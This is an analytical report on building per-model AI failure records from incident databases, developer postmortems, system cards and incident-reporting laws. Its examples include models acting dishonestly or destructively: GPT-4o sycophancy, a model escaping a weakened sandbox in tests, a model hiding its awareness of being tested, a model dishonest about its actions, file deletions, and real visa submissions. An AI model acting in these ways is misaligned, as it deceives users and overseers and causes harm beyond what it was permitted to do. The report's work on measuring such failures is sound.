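Incidents are often hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty components entered the process, or when the harm ended, since some families had lost children to foster care. Under the editors' guide, editors use the date of the event if they can, then the date of the first harm, and the date of a lawsuit or first news report only if nothing better exists. A compiler should copy the basis for the date along with the date, because a publication date is a poor guide to which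 version of a model was running.

The scandal also shows why recurring failures are hard to count, since harm to thousands of families could be counted as one incident or as thousands. The AI Incident Database calls a separate event a variant if it involves the same system as an existing incident and has similar causes and harm. But the guide advises editors not to use this label if the system is unknown in either event, so repeated failures of an unidentified model are harder to connect as well as to attribute.

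Counting incident numbers can also give too high a total. Editors may assign one number to a disinformation campaign and another to a notable deepfake within it, sometimes citing the same article for both. Anyone counting the numbers would then count the deepfake twice unless they checked the links between related incidents.

Other harms have no identifiable victim. In one entry, YouTube reportedly recommended election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues doubt that each viewer was directly harmed, though they see a danger to society. They include such cases and describe them as perhaps the hardest to compare with others. A severity grade based on the number of people injured could not be applied to them.

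Even the developer can't recover some facts, because its logs are incomplete or lost. It also often stays uncertain, even after an investigation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues argue that databases should record this uncertainty and carry on, as aviation and computer security have done. Editors may also reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, so a compiler needs to note the date of the database snapshot used for each label.

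### The classification schemes

Several research groups have added their own labels to the AI Incident Database, and the schemes answer different questions.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies harm as tangible, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, or intangible, which often depends on social norms. Its scheme also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme classifies causes. An annotator records what the system was for, which techniques it used and what technical fault could explain the outcome, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential".

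MIT classifies incidents under two schemes. The causal scheme covers whether a human or an AI caused the outcome, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The other scheme sorts incidents into seven subject domains with 24 subdomains.

For the Lines case, an annotator using CSET's scheme would probably record an alleged tangible harm to health. Under MIT's causal scheme, it would be an unintended outcome after deployment, with the AI as the alleged cause. Someone using GMF could mark the chatbot's purpose as known, but the public sources would support only a "potential" technical cause. None of these labels identifies the model snapshot involved. GMF's entry for techniques might contain "transformer", but that describes nearly every current chatbot.

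Only some of the incidents in the database are labeled. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, it had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that none of the schemes hosted there had been applied to the full database. A researcher who filters on a CSET label therefore also excludes incidents that no annotator has labeled under that scheme.

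Automated labelling could close the gap. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* gives each incident a classification, severity scores and a rating of confidence in the analysis. Automation also introduces a new source of error, which MIT has begun to measure by comparing eight language models with two expert reviewers. Human annotators also disagree with one another, and CSET's team reduced these differences by refining definitions and examples but could not eliminate them.

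GMF's "known" and "potential" labels are its most useful feature for a per-model record. They would suit the column for confidence in attribution, because "GPT-4o, known" and "GPT-4o, potential" are different claims.

### What press coverage leaves out

Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. According to Atherton and McGregor, this reliance favours dramatic events covered in English and probably over-represents wealthy countries and prominent companies. Harm inside private organizations or in routine administration is more likely to be missing.

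Incidents receive uneven attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, an average of about five each. The alleged suicide attempt in the Lines case has one report, while a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall has 27. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of severity, because it mostly reflects news value.

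For chatbots, the databases probably undercount failures of little-known products, because a famous name helps make a failure newsworthy. If ChatGPT gives someone dangerous advice, reporters are more likely to cover it. A model inside an insurer's claims software could make similar mistakes for months without customers learning that AI was involved. ChatGPT's many entries also reflect its very large number of users, and the databases offer no way to separate the effect of use from that of fame. The OECD plots incidents as a share of all AI news events, which corrects for growth in AI coverage but not for how much people use each product.

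Editors' choices also shape the record. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. This added cases that international outlets had ignored, and Atherton warns against reading the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs. A similar cluster could form around a model if an editor spent a month going through lawsuits against its developer.

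The AI Incident Database normally excludes outages, degraded performance and false answers that nobody acted on, even when the press covers them, so a model could get noticeably worse for weeks without an entry. An outage that draws thousands of complaints is still excluded unless someone documents a serious consequence.

An empty search result is weak evidence of good behaviour. The compiler should write "none found" with the date and the databases searched, and record zero failures only when someone monitored the model closely enough to have noticed one.

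### Learning from events or ranking models?

The people who run these databases could fairly reply that much of this criticism misses their purpose. An engineer trying to avoid another company's mistake needs to know what went wrong and in what circumstances, and one vivid case can be enough. A complete collection and a correct version number matter much less for that purpose. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

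Ranking models by their incident counts could also make the data worse. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that safety depends on a blameless culture like aviation's, and that companies are reluctant to report harm because a written record can become evidence against them in court. If buyers began choosing models by these counts, developers would have another reason not to report incidents.

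This is a good argument against ranking by raw counts. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the model out of the entry, since engineers trying to prevent a repeat also need to know which system failed. The founders are also interested in measurement. McGregor calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms", and one question in the May slides is whether AI is getting safer for each unit of use. The slides use the example of self-driving cars, where the denominator is miles travelled. Public databases have no comparable measure of use for a chatbot model.

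In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) suggests linking incident reports to the public registries in which some governments list the AI systems they use. Someone compiling a model's record could then look up the system involved in an incident instead of relying on a journalist's description. The registries Turri describes include a system's purpose, techniques and responsible parties. They would also need a dated history of model versions before anyone could use them to identify which version of a model was involved.

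## What do developer postmortems and rollbacks show?

Developers know which model version they were running on a given day, and they sometimes publish part of that history after a failure. A postmortem is a developer's published account of what failed, why, and what the developer changed. Many postmortems describe a rollback, in which the developer returns users to an earlier model or configuration. Two postmortems from 2025, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, are detailed enough to fill several rows of a failure record, though neither fills every column.

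### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users even when this did them no good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday.

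| Dates | What ChatGPT users got |
|---|---|
| 24 to 25 April | The old or the new version, as the rollout proceeded |
| 25 to 27 April | The update with its original system prompt |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | The update with a revised system prompt |
| 28 to 29 April | Either version, during a rollback of about 24 hours |
| From 29 April | An earlier version of GPT-4o |

Complaints from the Saturday and the Monday may concern different configurations, so an entry labeled only "GPT-4o, April 2025" is not specific enough.

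OpenAI traces the change to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-based reward to see whether the sycophancy went away, so a compiler should record the cause as probable.

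The account of the pre-release checks is more useful for a back-test. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own specification discourages it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

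In this documented case, the pre-release measures were misleading for different reasons. The offline evaluations didn't cover sycophancy, so they couldn't detect it. The A/B test may well have accurately measured whether people liked the model over a short period, but OpenAI treated their approval as a sign that the model was ready.

The A/B test was probably also a poor independent check. OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its metrics for such tests, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't say which metric decided the result, but it suggests that researchers should check whether a score and a training signal share a source before treating the score as a forecast.

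The case is weak statistical evidence. OpenAI said the update's scores looked good but didn't publish them, so a researcher can record the direction of the forecast but not its size. We also know about the testers' unease because the launch went badly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it describes the testers' misgivings for only this one. If testers had also felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, their instincts would look less reliable.

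The start date is less certain than the table suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming the "last couple" of GPT-4o updates. If Altman was being precise, an earlier update had the same fault to some degree, and the version OpenAI restored may have had it too. The lawsuit over Michael Lines's overdose alleges that GPT-4o validated delusions in March 2025, weeks before the update OpenAI withdrew. The rollback is evidence that one dated update was sycophantic, but it doesn't establish when sycophancy in GPT-4o began or ended.

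### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's case is different because the model weights stayed the same. The faults were in the serving system, the hardware and software that run a model for its users. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach the models through Anthropic's own services or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The table draws on Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

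| Bug | Models and dates | Where | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error: some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix begun 4 September and complete by 16 September, or 18 September on Bedrock | Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Vertex AI | 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour; peak of 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
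| Corrupted output: stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Anthropic's own API, on TPUs | Not given |
| Compiler fault: the software sometimes discarded the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3, until 12 September, and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own API, on TPUs | Not given |

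The routing error shows why a record needs to state what each percentage measures. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. Misrouting peaked at 16% of requests on 31 August, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

The second figure can be so much higher because people send many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. But the requests weren't independent. Once the system had sent a conversation to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too, so some people had a much larger share of their messages misrouted that month than the average.

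The compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely token (a word or part of a word) from the model's choices. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, drops the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. On Anthropic's TPUs, some steps in this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could give different results for which token was most likely.

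Anthropic had noticed a version of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Even turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour. An outsider who tried the prompt from a user's complaint once and got a good answer would have learned very little, so someone compiling failure records shouldn't mark the complaint as refuted on that basis.

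### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Before an infrastructure change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tries the change on a small group. None of this caught the bugs. The company says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task.

A rough calculation shows that a benchmark had little chance of detecting the misrouted requests. If a model normally scores 80% on a 500-question test, sampling error alone would move the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one set of questions to another. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them produced wrong answers, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points. At the 16% peak, the score could fall by nearly 13 points, an obvious drop, but only a test run on the live system during those hours would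 detect it. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Its engineers also had trouble using the complaints they received. Privacy controls limit when staff can read users' conversations, particularly conversations users haven't submitted as feedback. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

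These bugs count against the service customers were paying for, but they should not count against a forecast based on Sonnet 4's weights alone. A compiler can use the same entry to assess both if it records that the fault was in the configuration.

### How the account changed

Anthropic also kept a public status log during the episode. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice that dates the Opus 4.1 problem from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. The later postmortem gives only the days, but adds that the same bug affected Sonnet 4 for longer.

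On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the compiler bug. On 12 September, the company added Opus 3. By 17 September, it was confident only that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5. User reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the bug, and engineers had been unable to reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's postmortem gives two dates for the code change behind the compiler fault, 25 August and 26 August. It is dated 17 September but lists the routing fix as having reached Bedrock "by September 18", so either Anthropic was giving a scheduled date or it edited the page afterwards. A day's difference rarely matters for a six-month observation window, but it could matter to a customer trying to match a bad answer to a bug. Whoever compiles the record should keep a dated copy of each version of the postmortem.

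OpenAI's account changed too. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It didn't mention the testers or the test results, which appeared in the fuller account on 2 May. A row filled in from the first post alone would lack the evidence that makes the case useful for a back-test.

### What a postmortem adds to press coverage

Engadget reported the GPT-4o rollback quickly and, as far as the later account shows, accurately, but its article lacks the information for several columns of a failure record.

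| Detail | Engadget on GPT-4o | OpenAI's postmortem | Anthropic's postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Late last week" | 24 to 25 April | A date for each bug |
| End | Late Tuesday | Rollback begun 28 April, about 24 hours long | Dates by bug, and sometimes by model or platform |
| Affected version | The new GPT-4o | The 25 April update, without a snapshot identifier | Five named models |
| Share of traffic | None | None | For one bug of the three |
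| Cause | Short-term feedback, quoting OpenAI | A new reward signal combined with other changes | A routing error, a misconfiguration and a compiler fault |
| Pre-release checks | None | Good test results, uneasy testers | Benchmarks and small trial releases missed the bugs |

The most serious omission in OpenAI's account is the share of traffic that the update handled. The company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it didn't say how many conversations the update handled or how many of them went wrong. We can grade the episode's severity and say that very many people could have encountered it, but we can't calculate a failure rate.

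Most later disclosures give less information than either of these. An exception is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, another full account, published in April 2026. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI acknowledged user complaints about GPT-5.5 that spring in a single post on X by the head of Codex, its coding tool. The post said that the model had been performing worse for some users. A compiler can record the model name and an approximate date from that post, but has to leave the cause blank.

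OpenAI had given more detail the year before. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* explains that the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate a rise in complaints about Codex around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage and product metrics had shown no immediate evidence of a problem, much as Anthropic's evaluations had missed the serving bugs a few weeks earlier.

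In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. According to the OpenAI statement reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users gave Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model would try to set up a temporary folder and mistakenly delete the user's home folder. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI's system card had described similar behaviour, with the model taking destructive steps instead of asking, so pre-release testing had given some warning of the problem.

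OpenAI promised a postmortem on the deletions within days. Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, a later briefing based on The Decoder's reporting, says that the cause was a cleanup routine that ran on the wrong folder, and that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI's statement attributes the mistake to the model, but the fix was a change to Codex. That difference matters for a per-model record because another company's software might run GPT-5.6 without Codex's new check.

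Status pages give the least detail of these sources. OpenAI named the model and three affected services in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice it opened on 27 October, but initially said only that it was investigating. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that it had found the cause of a rise in errors and deployed a fix, but did not say what the cause was.

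In a status notice, "degraded performance" can mean worse answers or no answers. IT Magazine's *Google bestätigt Ausfall der Gemini-App* reported that Google blamed a slow backend database when its Gemini app stopped responding. That outage belongs under availability rather than model behaviour, because the reported fault was in the database. If it's unclear which kind of problem a notice describes, the compiler should enter "unknown" and check the page again later.

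### Why did the developer roll back?

A rollback is a convenient outcome label because it has a date and either happened or didn't. It also doesn't require anyone to judge how flattering an answer must be to count as sycophantic. But developers roll back changes for many reasons, so a record that counts every rollback as a failure will mislabel some of them.

At minimum, the reason field needs codes for fault, cost, user preference, retirement and government order. A developer may replace a model with a cheaper one or retire a model that few people still use, and neither decision means that the withdrawn model misbehaved. User preference is harder to distinguish from fault. For example, Anthropic reversed a change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort after feedback from users, many of whom regarded the change as a fault.

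Two more codes, policy and precaution, prove useful once we look at real cases:

| Event | What the developer reversed | Reason | Does it show a model failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A model update | Fault | Yes |
| Haiku 3.5, September 2025 | Serving code | Fault | Yes, in the configuration; the weights were sound |
| Sonnet 4 and the compiler fault, September 2025 | Serving code | Precaution | No, the engineers couldn't reproduce the bug |
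| Fable 5, 10 June 2026 | Hidden restrictions on some answers | Policy | Not in the model; the developer admitted a poor decision |
| Two Anthropic models, 12 June 2026 | Access to the models | Government order | Not by itself |

The Sonnet 4 row records a precaution. Anthropic rolled back code on that model without evidence that the compiler fault had affected it. Counting the rollback as a failure would give a developer that acted early a worse record than one that waited for proof.

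Anthropic reversed its policy of hidden restrictions on Fable 5. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had altered some answers about language-model research without telling users, to stop people from using Claude to build other AI models. After criticism, Anthropic withdrew the mechanism on 10 June, two days after introducing it, and said it would in future show users when it blocked or redirected a request. The model was working as Anthropic had set it up to, but users could still fairly complain that the answers broke a reasonable standard of honesty. The entry should therefore name the developer's policy as the source of the problem.

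Two days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). We can't tell from the order alone whether the government acted because a model had done something dangerous, because of what it could do in the wrong hands, or for reasons of foreign policy. If officials publish evidence of a specific failure, the compiler can add that failure as a separate row with its own date.

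The withdrawal still affects the record because the models were unavailable for 19 days, when the public could hardly have reported new failures. A failure rate per day of availability should exclude those days, because including them would make the models look slightly safer than they were.

Some decisions resemble rollbacks but don't count because they come before deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. The model had no public users, so there is no outcome to label. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch.

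Cancellations also make back-tests harder. If developers hold back the models that do worst in testing, researchers can observe outcomes only for the models that were released. Those models' scores will be closer together, so a test that was very good at catching bad models could appear to predict almost nothing. A careful researcher would list cancelled models alongside the results, with no outcome label.

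We can infer even less from the absence of a rollback. Altman told developers that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing while concentrating on coding and reasoning, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*. The proposed remedy was better writing in future versions. Returning everyone to an older model would also have removed the improvements in coding. OpenAI likewise dealt with the deleted files by changing Codex and its documentation. A record based on rollbacks will therefore include sudden faults in updates that a developer can easily undo, but miss many faults that arrive with something users want to keep.

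### Who publishes, and at what cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 postmortems voluntarily. The fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes gives a developer's lawyers a good reason to object to publishing them. In a lawsuit, the other side would ask for any internal account of how a harm came about during discovery, the stage when each side can demand the other's records.

The risk has grown. McGregor points to the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI and to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, with about 2,000 other cases waiting on the result. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and has asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. While a request like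 that is pending, a frank account of a failed launch could help the plaintiff.

California's suit over the Hugging Face breach came about four months after OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. A cautious lawyer would notice that timing, though it doesn't prove the announcement led to the suit, and Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to their liability. This could make products safer, but it would leave anyone compiling failure records outside the company with nothing to read. McGregor also observes that many companies already gather user complaints and bug reports without describing them as harm. Both 2025 postmortems do something similar. Anthropic writes about "degraded" responses, and OpenAI says that sycophancy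 can raise safety concerns but doesn't describe anyone who was harmed. We should expect postmortems to cover quality faults more than injuries.

How much a company explains can greatly affect its failure count. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem covers three bugs and five models. Making a row for each bug and each model it affected or may have affected produces seven rows, five confirmed and two possible. OpenAI's post about GPT-5.5 produces one row. These counts make Anthropic look far worse, largely because it explained more, but we don't know which company's users had the worse experience.

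The simplest way to reduce the bias against developers who disclose more is to record how each failure became public, whether through a full postmortem, a status notice, an executive's remark or the press alone. A researcher can then group all the rows from one episode, or check whether a ranking changes when details found only in postmortems are left out. This can't recover failures that a developer never mentioned.

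Publishing a postmortem arguably helps a company more than it hurts. In September 2025 many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly giving them a worse model when demand was high. The postmortem let the company deny this and offer a specific, checkable explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an engineer at OpenAI, a competitor, praising the people who did the debugging and the write-up. It also quotes a software developer who used the published code to criticize an apparent lack of unit tests, a criticism Anthropic could have avoided by saying less.

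The response in April 2026 was cooler. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users had already cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. One welcomed the postmortem but doubted that it covered every problem, and another complained that the admission came on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. These individual comments don't show whether the postmortem kept customers who would otherwise have left, but they suggest that users give a company less credit for an explanation that follows weeks of apparent denial.

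Trust also gives developers a stronger motive to explain a fault when complaints are already public. OpenAI and Anthropic were both responding to users who had noticed something wrong, so an explanation could improve their standing. A developer has less to gain from disclosing a fault that nobody else has noticed. Google, for example, did not confirm until September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. The confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal investigation (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*).

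## What do system cards and legally required reports add?

Developers usually publish a postmortem because users have complained. System cards and legally required reports don't depend on complaints. Developers publish a system card with most major releases. These cards are public but mostly cover the period before release. Laws in California, New York and the EU also set deadlines for telling officials about certain serious events. The resulting reports describe real events, but few people outside government can read them.

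### What is in a system card?

A system card typically contains test scores for ability and safety, the results of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, a description of the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. State laws now require some of this content. California requires developers to publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessments before deploying a new or substantially modified one, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

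New York has a similar requirement that also covers how much outside evaluators were involved. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that a system card containing the required information satisfies the law. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must justify the redactions and keep records.

Almost all the figures in a system card come from tests run before release, so they are predictors. A researcher who used them as outcomes would only be checking one test against another.

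In November 2026, for example, Anthropic published a comparison of its models alongside Claude Mythos 5.2. It had deliberately weakened a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems) and tested the models inside it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The models faced the same test, so we can compare the figures. Mythos 5 clearly did much worse, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% may be chance, since in a test of 1,000 scenarios it would be only two scenarios.

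We can't infer from these figures how often the models would do the same for customers, who don't normally run them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic also found that, compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A back-test should therefore treat the percentages as forecasts and take its outcomes from other sources.

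Developers have also become less open about what happens after deployment. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with lower scores for disclosure about this stage, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

### When a card changes after release

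A system card can provide information about outcomes if the developer updates it after people start using the model. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 card about sensitive conversations, such as those with users in emotional distress. The addendum compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one dated 15 August and one launched on 3 October. The dates are the most useful part for a failure record, because complaints about "GPT-5" from September and from late October probably concern different versions. The scores are less useful because they come from OpenAI's tests. They can show that the August version did worse by OpenAI's standard, but not how many distressed people received a poor answer.

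Revisions have different consequences for the record, depending on what changed:

| Type of change | What the compiler should do |
|---|---|
| Corrected measurement | Keep both scores and add no failure |
| Newly found behaviour | Add a failure if the behaviour occurred in public use |
| Altered safeguard | Start a new configuration on the date of the change and look for the reason |

A developer may discover that its automated grader missed some harmful answers and revise a model's reported failure rate on a test from 2% to 5%. There is no new failure to record, because the model hasn't changed. The main back-test should still use 2%, the figure available at release, but a researcher can separately report the result using 5%.

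OpenAI's addendum mainly describes a change to a safeguard, the way the model responds to distress. The change suggests that OpenAI was dissatisfied with the earlier version. Like a rollback, though, it isn't proof of a failure by itself, because developers also improve safeguards that have worked reasonably well.

Newly found behaviour is the most valuable change to a system card for this purpose, but developers don't always put it in the card. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a separate account of unintended actions by its models that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found and used the real form on a live government website. Someone compiling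 records only from Anthropic's system cards could easily have missed this episode. Because it happened in an internal test, it should have a row but not count towards the outcome label.

If a developer doesn't publish a changelog, a compiler can reconstruct one from saved copies of the system card. The earliest copy should come from release day if possible, because a developer can replace a PDF without changing its web address. Public web archives may have other copies, although they sometimes save only the page that links to a card. A text comparison program will then mark the passages that differ. The compiler should check tables by eye, because extracting text from a PDF often scrambles the columns.

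This method gives a range of dates for each change. If a figure differs between copies saved on 3 March and 20 March, the developer changed it between those days. Comparing the copies doesn't show why, so compilers should record the reason as "unknown" until the developer explains the edit. New York's law requires such explanations for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage serious risks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that large developers must publish material changes to a framework, and the justification for them, within 30 days. A similar rule for system cards would save compilers much of this work.

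### What must developers report to officials?

The reporting laws set different deadlines and name different recipients. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
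| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators |
| Model version | Not among the required items | Not mentioned in National Law Review's guide | Template has fields for software and firmware versions |
| What the public may see | A yearly anonymized summary, from 2027 | A yearly public summary | No duty to publish individual reports |

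Both state laws also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York this warning doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois will have similar rules, plus independent audits, from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

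California's form requires only four items, according to the copy of the law on the legal website CounselStack: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could complete all four accurately without identifying the snapshot or even naming the model. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

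The European template is better for attribution. Sidhu and colleagues note that it has fields for a product's EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. It also has separate fields for when an incident began, when it ended and when someone detected it. But it doesn't define the end date, which could mean the day the provider fixed the fault or the day the harm stopped.

Even a complete European report might not identify the language model. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the provider of that software files the report. The software's version number may not show which model it was using. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

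Article 73 may also take effect later than planned, because it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed postponing in November 2025. A compiler should check which rules were in force on the date of the incident before treating the absence of a report as meaningful.

The state deadlines can also understate how long after an incident a report arrives, because they start when the developer finds out about it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The company didn't detect it for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. The tip probably fell below the legal thresholds. If it had qualified, California's 15-day deadline would have expired 87 days after the event, and New York's 72-hour deadline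 75 days after.

Many models fall outside both state laws because their developers used too little computing power to train them. California encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models but doesn't require it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that open models and AI agents also need independent incident reporting. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices.

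### What has become public so far?

No individual report filed under these laws appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the laws seem to have given outsiders nothing to add to a failure record. New York's reporting requirement hasn't taken effect, and California's emergency office doesn't have to produce summaries until 2027. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. It also notes that the public learned of that year's incidents from researchers, AI companies, the businesses their agents had breached and government evaluators.

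The first California summary may not change this much. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, the information must be anonymous and aggregated, and the underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law. The summary must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's annual report will summarize reported incidents and include observations on model safety, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, but a summary need not name a model.

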